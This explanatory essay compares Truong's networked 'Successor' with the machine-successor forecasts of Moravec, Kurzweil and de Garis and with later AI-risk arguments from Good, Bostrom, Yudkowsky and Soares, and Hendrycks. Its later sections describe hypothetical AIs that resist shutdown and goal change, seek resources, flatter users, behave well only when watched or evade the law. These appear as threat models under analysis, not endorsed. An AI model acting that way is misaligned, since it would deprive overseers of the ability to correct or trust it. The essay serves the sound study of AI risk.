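# Jean-Michel Truong's Successor compared with Moravec, Kurzweil, de Garis and later arguments about AI risk

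## What is Truong's Successor, and how is it supposed to replace humanity?

Around 2000, the French novelist and essayist Jean-Michel Truong argued that an artificial form of life and intelligence, which he called the Successor, would replace humanity. He expected it to emerge from computer networks without any laboratory setting out to build it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis made better-known forecasts of machine successors to humanity, and most of the present debate about the dangers of AI came later.

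In that later debate, a superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI's aims and behavior match what its makers, or humanity, intend, and an AI is misaligned when they don't match. The fear is that a misaligned superintelligence would end human control or human life. These terms fit Truong's Successor badly, because it arises from a network and has no single maker whose intentions it could fail to match.

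### Truong and his two books

Truong was born on 16 April 1950 in Wasselonne, Alsace. Author Wars' *Jean-Michel Truong*, an entry in an online fiction database, lists his legal name as Xuân Truong Ngoc and his other forenames as Jean-Michel Charles. According to LibraryThing's user-edited profile, *Jean-Michel Truong*, he studied at two universities in Strasbourg, Louis Pasteur and Marc Bloch, and has worked as a writer and lecturer.

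Truong's legal name links him to artificial intelligence. *Expert systems* (Bonnet, Haton and Truong-Ngoc, 1988) covers the principles and practice of programs that reason from rules engineers have collected from human specialists. Truong-Ngoc's first name is Jean-Michel, and he is very probably the novelist, though the identification rests on the name. If so, he had first-hand knowledge of a kind of AI in which people write every rule deliberately, which is nearly the opposite of an intelligence that grows unplanned.

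Denoël published Truong's novel *Le successeur de pierre* in Paris in 1999. It won the Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire, a French prize for science fiction and fantasy, in the category for novels in French. The title means "the successor of stone", but a French reader also hears "the successor of Peter", a customary term for the pope. The essay, *Totalement inhumaine* ("Totally Inhuman"), followed in 2001, according to the bibliography of David Paquin's *Le posthumain*, a study of posthuman ideas and their roots in cybernetics. The feminine adjective *inhumaine* cannot describe *le Successeur*, a masculine noun, but it could describe *intelligence* or *vie* (life), which are both feminine.

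The two books have to be read differently. An essayist who forecasts the succession is making a claim about the world, but a novelist may include it because it makes a better story, and a character can believe in it even if the author doesn't.

### From the network to the Successor

Truong's argument starts from computer networks and ends with humanity's replacement. Six steps must hold for the first to lead to the second. This report reconstructs the details of those steps from evolutionary theory and from other writers' views on networks and machines, most of those writers being French. An objection to one of the steps therefore counts against the general case for a Successor, but Truong's own version may not be open to it.

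1. The Successor consists of computers, the links between them, and the software and data that travel over the links. It has no single body, as a robot has. To call such a thing alive, one has to think that life is a matter of organisation and that flesh is only one way of carrying it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had prepared the ground for this in the 1940s, when he founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. As Paquin tells it, Wiener held that a living being and its artificial double share one informational model and differ only in the material that supports it. Anyone who accepts this has no reason to rule out life in silicon. Anyone who rejects it will see the network as a very large machine that people use, and will get off the argument here.

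2. Something in the network has to evolve. Evolution needs replicators: things that get copied with variation and selection, such as genes, pieces of code or ideas. Ideas in this role go by the name of memes. A text on memes in the archive of Ars Electronica, the Austrian festival of art and technology, sets the two older kinds side by side. An organism's genes, interacting with its environment, produce its body. A collection of memes has its counterpart to the body in the organised group of people who carry it, so that Mormon beliefs stand to Mormons roughly as genes stand to an animal. Code fits the same scheme. Programmers copy a routine that works, alter it for a new purpose and abandon the versions that fail, and none of them needs to be thinking about Darwin. The text also concedes a difficulty, which is that nobody can say in general where a group of meme carriers begins and ends.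 The Successor inherits the difficulty. If code plays the part of its genes, its body might be the machines alone, or it might include the people and firms that keep the machines running.

3. The network has to start behaving as an organised whole. This is emergence: the appearance of organised behaviour in a system of many interacting parts, though nobody designed it as a whole. The philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier (2002), in *La société de l’information ou la religion de l’insignifiance*, a lecture he gave in Lausanne in November 2001, described where theorists of the Internet could find support for such an idea. They could look to connectionism, the school of cognitive science that models the mind as a web of simple linked units. Connectionists had opened the prospect of explaining consciousness itself as emergent, an ability to refer to oneself that appears when separate elements connect.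 Besnier was no enthusiast. He thought that admirers of the Internet prized connection over comprehension, and he compared the network to the library in Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", which holds every possible arrangement of twenty-five symbols and is therefore almost entirely nonsense. The comparison does damage. A network can go on growing as that library does and understand nothing. Size and connection will not carry the argument past this point unless selection among the replicators also favours the versions that behave intelligently.

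4. People and firms supply the labour without intending the result. Besnier's lecture has a good illustration of this, though he told the story for another purpose. He had once questioned AI research about its ambitions, which seemed to him to carry on those of the wildest metaphysics. Some specialists answered that they had no idea what he was talking about: they tinkered with machines that were meant to make work and daily life easier. For the Successor thesis this is exactly the answer to expect. A firm that connects its stock records to its suppliers wants lower costs. It may well get them, and the network is now one firm larger. Nor does every participant have to gain. The Ars Electronica text notes that a meme can be useful to a group without being useful to each individual in it, and gives the traffic code as its example; a technical standard that firms adopt because the other firms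 already have is much the same. There is a price for this way of arguing. If nothing that the builders say about their purposes could count against the thesis, then the evidence for it has to come from what the network does.

5. Nobody is in a position to call a halt. Truong regards the succession as unstoppable, and the most obvious ground for that view is that the process has no centre. Besnier, summarising the philosopher Pierre Lévy, describes cyberspace as lacking any central command and as owing its shape only to the interaction of those who use it. Compare a case that Besnier mentions in passing. The biologist Jacques Testart, who helped to produce the first French test-tube baby, later called for a moratorium on research into assisted reproduction. Such a call at least has an addressee: a modest number of laboratories with directors and licences. A call to stop the growth of networks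 would have to go to everyone who writes software or buys a connection, and each of them has a private reason to carry on. Besnier also recalls the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had confessed his fear of the dehumanised world that he had helped to open up. One alarmed engineer subtracts very little from the whole. All this supports the claim that the network has no off switch, which is less than showing that nobody can steer it.

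6. Humans lose their place. French readers already knew a milder ending. The scientist Joël de Rosnay, in *L'homme symbiotique* (1995), foresaw a planetary organism, the "Cybionte", in which each human being would serve as a "neuron of the Earth", part of a nervous system that humans had themselves created. Besnier found even this chilling, because a neuron is interchangeable and has to be ready to make way for another. Still, an organism needs its neurons. De Rosnay's humans are absorbed, and they go on being useful. To get from absorption to succession, one has to add that the network will at some point do for itself what people now do for it: write its code, repair its hardware, find its energy. Nothing in the earlier steps guarantees this. A system can evolve, organise itself and escape everyone's control while remaining as dependent on human beings as a language is.

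The argument depends mostly on its last two steps, which are slightly in tension. The more the network depends on people to feed it, the easier it is to believe that they will keep feeding it without noticing where it leads. But as long as it depends on them, they could in principle stop, and it has not replaced them. A defender can reply that people first build up the network and only later become dispensable. That is coherent, but it leaves a period, perhaps a long one, in which the outcome still depends on what people do. During that period, the claim that nobody can stop it rests on how badly people coordinate.

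### What ends and what carries on

Truong describes the Successor as a form of life and a form of intelligence. Life and intelligence would therefore continue in another material, but humans would no longer carry them. Nothing in his description requires any particular person to survive the change.

How large a loss this is depends on what one thinks a human being is. Paquin quotes the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who in 1999 set out what she saw as the assumptions of posthuman thinking. On this view, the pattern of information matters more than the material that carries it, and having a biological body is an accident of history. Consciousness evolved late and is only part of a person, though we mistake it for the whole. The body is the first prosthesis that anyone learns to use, so replacing it with other prostheses continues a process that began before birth. There is also no absolute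 line between living organisms and cybernetic mechanisms. Someone who accepts all of this will think little of importance is lost when the Successor replaces the biological species.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio takes the opposite view. In the passage Paquin cites, Damasio accepts that a machine could reproduce the outward appearance of an emotion, but he thinks that reproducing the feeling would require reproducing the flesh, how the brain acts on it, and how the brain then senses the effects. Human consciousness took hundreds of millions of years of bodily evolution to produce, and Paquin concludes that for neuropsychologists who share Damasio's view, the idea of moving it to a digital medium has almost no substance. Paquin also reports Kurzweil's reply that nobody can measure consciousness objectively, as they can digestion, so it cannot simply be treated as another bodily process.

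Damasio's argument is about feeling, not competence. Even if he is right, a network without flesh might still solve problems, defend itself and spread, and it could then replace humanity without feeling anything. In that case intelligence would continue but experience would not, which is a far greater loss than the end of one biological species. How much would be lost therefore depends on whether the Successor would feel anything, and the thesis alone does not settle that.

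Emergence does not settle the matter either, although both camps appeal to it. The connectionists Besnier describes hope to produce consciousness by linking simple elements. Paquin uses the same idea to argue for the body's role, suggesting that consciousness might be an emergent property of the interaction between a very complex organism and its surroundings. To say that minds emerge is to say that nobody assembled them from a plan, which leaves open whether they can emerge from networked computers.

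Besnier worried about a different loss, which could come well before any succession. He argued that a person who agrees to be a node in the network agrees to have no meaning in himself. Such a person can still be counted as an individual but is no longer a subject, somebody who looks for reasons and a direction of his own. Besnier traced the appeal of this idea to French philosophers of the 1960s, who had grown suspicious of the human subject and had borrowed from cybernetics to describe "processes without a subject" in language, history or life. He was speaking of the Internet's admirers in general, but a Successor that arises with no author and no purpose is a nearly pure case of such a process. An audience brought up on those philosophers would have found it less strange than engineers would.

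### Thorström's reading of the novel

Science fiction about networks usually separates mind from body. Paquin's main example is William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984). The anthropologist David Tomas reads going online in the novel as a rite of passage that separates consciousness from the body and lets it travel alone. In Pat Cadigan's *Synners* (1991), a character spreads his awareness through the system and decides that the old piece of organic meat could never have grasped what he now perceives. These stories of escape assume that the self only occupies the body and can leave it.

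In a 2017 article, Tony Thorström examines how *Le successeur de pierre* narrates the entanglement of information and communication technologies with the processes by which a posthuman being takes material form and becomes able to act. He draws on Félix Guattari, Mark B. N. Hansen and Brian Rotman, three theorists of what humans can become. He concludes that Truong leads the reader to give up a human-centred, dualist view, which divides mind from body, and adopt an ontology of emergence. In this account of what exists, bodies and identities depend on their context and take shape through interactions with other things, including technologies, so no finished human self exists before those interactions.

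Thorström's reading complicates the idea of replacement. If human identity forms together with the machines around it, there may be no moment at which one complete being gives way to another, and someone living through the change could have trouble saying which side of it he was on. Thorström is writing about the fiction, however, and Truong's essay need not share the novel's ontology. The name Successor suggests a more distinct replacement, since in a succession one party ordinarily leaves and another takes its place.

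## How does the Successor differ from the machine heirs of Moravec, Kurzweil and de Garis?

Moravec, Kurzweil and de Garis all describe heirs that people build on purpose. Moravec's are robots, which he called humanity's "mind children" in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Humans make them, teach them and eventually leave the world to them. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, so the heir is humanity in altered form. De Garis's heir is the artilect, short for "artificial intellect", a machine that he thinks could become trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than a person. Nobody builds Truong's Successor on purpose, which affects whether any humans survive the change and whether anyone can refuse it.

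### How much computing a mind needs

Moravec, Kurzweil and de Garis start their forecasts from hardware. If computing gets cheaper at a steady rate, and one knows roughly how much of it a brain does, one can calculate when a cheap machine could do as much. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computation from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because biologists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs already did a similar job.

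1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image. The retina handles roughly ten images a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. A million detections take 100 million instructions, and ten rounds a second take a billion, which is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
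3. The human brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

The third step is the weakest. Moravec also gives neuron counts of 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would give 1 million MIPS, a hundred times less than scaling by volume. A factor of a hundred is between six and seven doublings. With computers doubling in power every 12 to 18 months, as they did in the 1980s and 1990s, this moves his date by only seven to ten years.

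Moravec checked the figure against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would need some 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a whole brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. That may be right, but nobody has measured the fraction independently, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, a third might have sounded plausible too.

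Moravec turned the estimate into a date by asking when that much computing power would cost about $1,000. He argued that humanlike machines would not make economic sense until then, because nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to do what millions of people can already do. The computers available to individual AI programs had reached 500 MIPS by 1998 and had to improve 200,000-fold, which takes between 17 and 18 doublings. One doubling a year gives a date of about 2016, one every 18 months gives 2024, and one every two years gives 2033. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach that level before 2030. He was about right on raw arithmetic speed. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers that went on sale in 2022, performs roughly 80 trillion operations a second.

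Hardware may not have been the main obstacle. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec replied that AI programs had made do with about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. He concluded that thirty years of disappointment proved little. In an earlier exchange of comments (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked why, if the typical researcher's computer sets the pace, we shouldn't fire most of the researchers and give supercomputers to the few who remain. His question exposes a gap in Moravec's argument, since a correlation between computing power and progress doesn't show how much of the progress came from people having ideas.

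Moravec had also been badly wrong before. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated the gap between computers and nervous systems at a factor of one million and said engineers could close it in ten years.

Kurzweil generalized the same curve into his law of accelerating returns, which holds that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so progress compounds. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) includes a simple mathematical model of this, in which V is the computing power that a given sum of money buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to make computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge (V = aW) and that knowledge grows in proportion to power (dW/dt = bV). Then dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises, and the curve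 bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. Moravec had found such a bend in the historical record, with a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980.

The model depends on knowledge keeping pace with computing power. If improvements instead get harder to find, so that dW/dt rises only with the square root of V, then W grows as the square of time, and doubling times lengthen, whereas Kurzweil needs them to shorten. Past data can show which pattern has held so far, but not that it will hold until 2045.

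Kurzweil places the singularity, a period of technical change so fast that it transforms human life, in 2045. He expects a computer to reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. The later date was familiar in France by the mid-2010s. Fondation Télécom (2015) described a supposed convergence on 2045, after which change would happen at the scale of the species rather than the individual.

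De Garis, who led a group designing artificial brains at Utah State University, reasoned from physical limits. His conference paper *The Artilect War*, which shares its title and theme with his 2005 book, starts with a hand-held object that stores one bit on each of its trillion trillion atoms. If each atom can switch in a quadrillionth of a second, the object can make about 10^40 switches a second. A brain has 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each, and each connection signals at up to ten bits a second, for a total of up to 10^16 bits a second. The object is therefore 10^24 times faster than a brain, and an artilect the size of an asteroid would be 10^36 times faster.

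These numbers measure switching, and de Garis calls the result godlike intelligence only if neuroscience first explains how brains use their circuits. He concedes that the supercomputers of his day were close to the brain's rate but far from intelligent. He expected memory to store one bit per atom by about 2020, but no memory chip on sale today does so.

### What becomes of the people

*Mind Children* contains the best-known description of mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer to run there. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, measures the outermost layer of brain tissue and writes a program that behaves as the tissue does. The patient can switch between the tissue and the program. When she notices no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. At the end, her skull is empty and her mind runs on a computer with a new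 body.

Moravec thinks a patient whose brain is replaced layer by layer survives, because a person is a pattern and the material is incidental. Hayles found the same assumption throughout posthuman thinking. Because the replacement is gradual, there is no moment at which the patient obviously dies. But someone who would reject replacing the whole brain at once has no strong reason to accept replacing it in layers.

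Moravec's retina estimate is for efficient programs that imitate the combined function of about a thousand neurons, so it doesn't show how much computing such an operation would need. It allows about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. Moravec says this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in that second. A hundred million MIPS might therefore be enough for a mind with human abilities but not enough to preserve a particular person's mind, so robots could inherit the world well before people could preserve their own minds in machines.

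People who don't upload have a gentler prospect in *Robot* (1999), where machines do the work and humans live off the proceeds, much as retired people do. It is less clear how long this would last. In a mailing-list post, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, the programmer Finney (1997) summarised Moravec as expecting a temporary stability, during which AIs in space leave the Earth alone for some time. The peaceful handover therefore depends on the machines being occupied elsewhere. Moravec himself compares advancing computers to a flood that had already covered arithmetic and rote memory, was reaching chess and theorem proving, and within another half century would cover the peaks of locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. He proposes that humans build arks rather than try to hold back the flood.

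Kurzweil expects humans to merge with machines rather than hand over to them. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects microscopic robots to connect the outer layers of the brain to computers in the 2030s, so that people think partly with machines and gradually do more of their thinking there. *Des ordinateurs intelligents...et conscients*, Gérard Blanc's French review of an earlier Kurzweil book, describes a harsher version, in which intelligent and perhaps conscious computers compete directly with human beings even as they allow people to "remake" themselves. Blanc asks what place that would leave for the human race. The answer depends on whether people merge with machines quickly enough to compete with them.

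de Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, an early draft of his book, attacks the idea of merging on similar grounds. He calls it naïve because it would avoid conflict only if all of humanity changed at the same rate. He also doubts that much of the human would remain. By his reckoning a grain of sugar could in principle hold trillions of times the computing capacity of a brain. Imagine, he says, a young mother who adds such a grain to her baby's brain. About a trillionth of the child's mental capacity would now go to human thoughts, and she would in effect have killed her baby and be holding an "artilect in human disguise".

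The ratio is speculative, but the objection doesn't depend on its exact value. If the machine part keeps growing and the biological part doesn't, nearly everything that happens in the merged person will eventually happen in the machine part. Kurzweil can reply that people already survive great changes between infancy and old age. That reply is fair if the changes are gradual and the person's memories and concerns persist, but it is much weaker for the baby, who has hardly any memories or concerns yet.

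Truong's Successor needs no passengers, so someone who wants personal survival would have to add uploading or merging to the thesis from outside.

### Whether anyone can refuse

Moravec's explanation of what drives the process is closer to Truong's than his focus on robots might imply. In his account, computing gets cheaper because firms that fail to keep up lose business, and machines take over a skill once they do it for less than a person would. No participant has to want humanity replaced, and neither do the firms that extend Truong's network. However, Moravec's firms make a product, which a government could in principle license, tax or ban from sale. That is harder to do with a network that nobody in particular owns.

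De Garis, unlike the others, expects people to treat succession as a decision and to kill each other over it. He thinks the dispute will begin with household robots. Owners will replace them every few years with smarter models, notice that the gap with humans is closing, and ask how far it should go. Some, whom he calls Cosmists, will want to build artilects and see this as humanity's destiny, almost as a religion. Others, the Terrans, will point out that artilects might come to see humans as pests, as humans see mosquitoes, and that the only way to reduce the risk to zero is never to build them. A possible third camp, the Cyborgs, will want to become artilects themselves, and the Terrans will treat them as Cosmists.

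de Garis then has political parties form along these lines. Assassins kill the heads of brain-building companies and arsonists attack robot factories. The Terrans seize control of a world government and begin to exterminate their opponents, who have seen it coming and have armed themselves. The Terrans can't afford to wait, because once artilects exist, humans would lose to them. This logic of preventive war is the strongest part of the forecast, since it works even if both sides would prefer peace.

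De Garis's evidence for the scale of the war is much weaker. He takes the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million), extends the curve to the late 21st century and arrives at billions, which he calls "gigadeath". Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. He also reports that when he asks lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, they split about evenly, though he had expected only a tenth to say yes. People who attend a lecture on artilects are not a representative sample of humanity, and a show of hands for Cosmism doesn't tell us how many would die for it.

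De Garis thinks the outcome is only partly open. Rivalry between the United States and China means that neither defence ministry can let the other get ahead in intelligent weapons, and he finds it hard to imagine anything but a mass political movement stopping the process. He lists among the Cosmist arguments the claim that artilects are inevitable "because we will choose to do it". If Truong's succession is unstoppable because it has no centre, the reason is nearly the opposite, since it can go ahead without anyone choosing it. The Terrans can threaten company heads and burn factories, but to stop the Successor they would have to fight everyone with an Internet connection, including themselves.

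| | Truong | Moravec | Kurzweil | de Garis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What succeeds us | An artificial form of life and intelligence in computer networks | Robots, along with uploaded human minds | Humans merged with machines | Artilects |
| What drives the process | The growth of networks, which nobody directs | Cheaper computing and competition between firms | Accelerating returns | Commercial and military rivalry, and Cosmist ambition |
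| Does any human person survive in it? | Not necessarily | Yes, by uploading | Yes, by merging | Only Cyborgs, whom Terrans would no longer count as human |
| Do humans choose it? | No | They can choose to upload, but hardly to stop the machines | They choose their own enhancements, while the trend continues regardless | Yes, through politics and probably war |
| Author's attitude | Regards it as unstoppable | Welcomes the robots as offspring | Optimistic | Torn between awe and horror |

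De Garis is unusually frank about his ambivalence. "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist," he writes, and he explains why by imagining a visitor who came to Earth three billion years ago and altered all the bacteria so that they could never evolve into anything larger. Beethoven would never have existed, and de Garis thinks that would have been a tragedy, even though multicelled creatures have eaten countless bacteria. Publicly he sides with the Terrans, to the extent of wanting humanity to have the choice. Moravec and Kurzweil have less reason to feel torn, since each describes a way for humans to join the machines.

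Truong could have known some of this work. *Mind Children* preceded his novel by eleven years, and Finney was already discussing a *Wired* interview with de Garis in 1997. But the resemblances don't establish that he borrowed from any of them, since the English writer Samuel Butler had already suggested in 1863 that humans were creating their own successors in the form of machines.

### The dates against current forecasts

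The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025 and has revised its forecasts several times since. In the November revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By their definition, this will have happened when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

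Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic is now progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 per cent under even their most aggressive model.

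The group's forecasts have changed considerably. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The November shift is much larger and depends heavily on one estimate about one company, though several simpler extrapolations in the same update also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

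If the November forecast is roughly right, Kurzweil's date of 2029 was slightly late, and Moravec's estimate of half a century for machines to match the last human abilities was too long for most intellectual work. De Garis's estimate would be the furthest off. In 2001 he expected to live another 30 to 40 years and thought artilects would take longer than that. He defended continuing his research by arguing that humanity had decades to debate the question before it became urgent. Lifland and colleagues now call it incredibly urgent to pause or slow the most advanced AI development.

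The forecast matters to Truong's thesis mainly at the last step, when the network starts to do for itself what people now do for it. AI that outperforms every human researcher could write the network's code, but someone would still have to repair the hardware and keep the power on. Even the more advanced milestone, which the forecasters describe as the automation of all white-collar work, leaves out much of the manual skill that Moravec expected machines to master last.

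## Would a successor emerge from a network, or be built as an agent?

The people who extend Truong's network don't know what they are making, since each of them adds only a connection or a program. Most writing about AI risk has assumed something closer to a company training an AI to do research, where engineers knowingly build an agent and then lose control of it. An agent here is a system that chooses actions to bring about a goal. Over time, the argument has come to depend less on what the engineers intend, and some recent versions hardly require an agent.

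### An agent that outgrows its makers

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, supplied the first step in 1965, in a passage quoted in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014; extract on Bookmate). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those would design better ones still, causing an "intelligence explosion". People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the first machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

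Good's definition alone doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. Suppose each generation of machines is 50 per cent better at design than the one that made it. After 20 generations, design ability is more than 3,000 times its starting level. But if each gain is half the size of the last (50 per cent, then 25, then 12.5), ability never reaches 2.4 times its starting level. Whether progress explodes or levels off depends on the empirical question of how quickly improvements get harder to find.

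The explosion does not require a single machine either, since a network of machines and people could improve itself in the same way. The word "docile" does imply an agent, because only something with aims of its own can fail to be docile. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) had already said that the explosion might bring utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

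Bostrom, a philosopher, explained why a machine without that aim would be dangerous. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defended two claims that his 2014 book later made famous. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach, or to calculating the digits of pi forever. Bostrom argues that its intelligence would not necessarily lead it to abandon such a pointless goal, because it could understand any truth about objective value without being moved by it, or plan brilliantly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp such truths.

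This is a claim about which minds are possible. It doesn't show which goals a real AI is likely to have, and Bostrom doesn't say it does.

His second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, still allows some prediction. Certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, the machine that calculates pi would produce no more digits if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own survival. It would also stop calculating if someone gave it a new goal, so it has a reason to protect its current one. Boudry and Friederich's summary of this argument in *The Selfish Machine?* also includes power seeking and the accumulation of resources, and the pi machine could use more computers and electricity. People use electricity too, and they can reach the off switch, so the machine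 could come into conflict with them without hating them.

The reasoning is strong for agents whose goals extend far into the future, but much weaker for a system that answers one question and has no goals beyond that. Bostrom also describes agents that would deliberately change their own goals, for example to become trustworthy partners in a bargain. Even so, firms want AI that can carry out long projects, which it could not finish if it were switched off halfway.

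In one passage Bostrom comes close to Truong's idea of a successor with no single body. Software agents could copy themselves, swap memories and download skills, so a population of them might work more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. Bodies and personalities would come and go, so he suggests that what persists in the soup might be best identified by its final values. But Bostrom's argument still requires something in the soup to have a goal, whereas Truong's network could in principle grow and displace people without any part of it having a goal that covers the whole.

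### Aims that nobody chose

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that engineers can't write an agent's goal the way they write a line of code. If they are right, Good's advice is hard to follow. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their prediction that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

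The reason lies in how developers make modern AI. They start with a very large set of numbers, measure how well the resulting system performs, and use gradient descent to adjust the numbers so that it performs slightly better. They repeat this an enormous number of times. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the book's online resources, compares the result to a squirrel. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so squirrels now have an urge to hide nuts, though they needn't know anything about winter or genes. The instinct evolved because it was easier to produce than the ability to plan. Human taste is similar. Sweetness was a reasonable guide to nutrition until people learned to manufacture sweets, and now the tastiest foods are bad for them.

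In the same way, gradient descent keeps whatever mechanism improves the score, whether or not the developers intended it. A chatbot whose answers people rate highly may have acquired a tendency to help people or a tendency to win their approval, since either could earn high ratings. Yudkowsky and Soares point to chatbots that flatter users, sometimes even feeding a psychosis, as a sign that the second tendency is real. They argue that a superintelligence with many such tendencies would pursue something that looks pointless to us, and that our extinction would be a side effect.

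The flattery is good evidence that training can miss its target, but weaker evidence that the miss must be fatal, since developers can see flattery and train against it. A LessWrong post, *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, objects that training a model for a particular task resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. That seems right, because developers decide what to reward, watch the results and change the reward, which nobody did when squirrels evolved.

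Breeders, however, can only select for what they can observe. A breeder who never leaves the room can't tell a dog that is always gentle from one that is gentle only when watched, so the breeding analogy doesn't remove the ambiguity in the ratings.

This version of the argument is closer to Truong's. Good hoped that people would build the machine and also choose its aims. Yudkowsky and Soares think people still build it but do not choose its aims. They liken the human role in AI development to that of natural selection and deny that it is engineering. Truong's Successor has neither builders nor chosen aims. The remaining difference still matters in practice, because a training run, unlike the growth of a network, has an owner and a location.

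### Natural selection among AIs

Yudkowsky and Soares use natural selection as an analogy for what happens inside one training run. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection will literally operate on the whole population of AIs. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin and maintains that AIs will meet all of them.

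1. Variation: individuals differ. Companies and armies will adapt AIs to their own purposes, so there will be many kinds.
2. Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers copy code, reuse training data and imitate successful rivals. Exact reproduction isn't necessary.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others. Users adopt an AI that is accurate or cheap, but they may also keep one that merely appears useful, or that has become too awkward to remove.

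Hendrycks uses the Price equation to generalise beyond biology. The equation describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies are faithful, the change equals Cov(w, z) / w̄, where z is the trait, w is the number of copies each variant leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far w and z rise and fall together.

In one of Hendrycks's examples, some firms tell their AIs never to break the law, and less scrupulous firms tell theirs not to get caught. Suppose the two kinds of AI start out equally common, and each law-abiding AI leaves one copy while each unscrupulous one leaves 1.2 on average. Dividing the covariance, 0.05, by the average number of copies, 1.1, gives a rise of about 4.5 percentage points, so the unscrupulous share goes from 50 per cent to about 54.5 per cent in one round. After ten rounds it is 86 per cent.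 This can happen without any firm wanting a world of unscrupulous AIs or any AI intending anything. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because of their effects, as biologists do when they write about cuckoos.

But the same equation can also show the unscrupulous kind declining. If fines and lost customers cut it to 0.8 copies, its share falls to about 44 per cent in the first round. The outcome therefore depends on which traits lead to more copies in a given environment, which Lewontin's conditions don't specify.

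Boudry and Friederich press this objection. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but deny that it is a typical case, because engineers foresee the effects of their changes, borrow ideas from rival systems and sometimes start again from scratch. They compare this to animal breeding, which produces domesticated animals and has often selected for docility. Even intense competition between breeders doesn't have to produce aggressive dogs. They also point out that flying has become far safer even though aviation is a competitive industry.

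Hendrycks gives a partial answer from the history of AI. Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect. The systems that replaced it learned for themselves and performed better, but their makers understood them less well. Buyers have repeatedly accepted less transparency in return for more ability. This doesn't show that they will accept treachery, but less transparency does make treachery harder to notice, whereas an airline crash is obvious.

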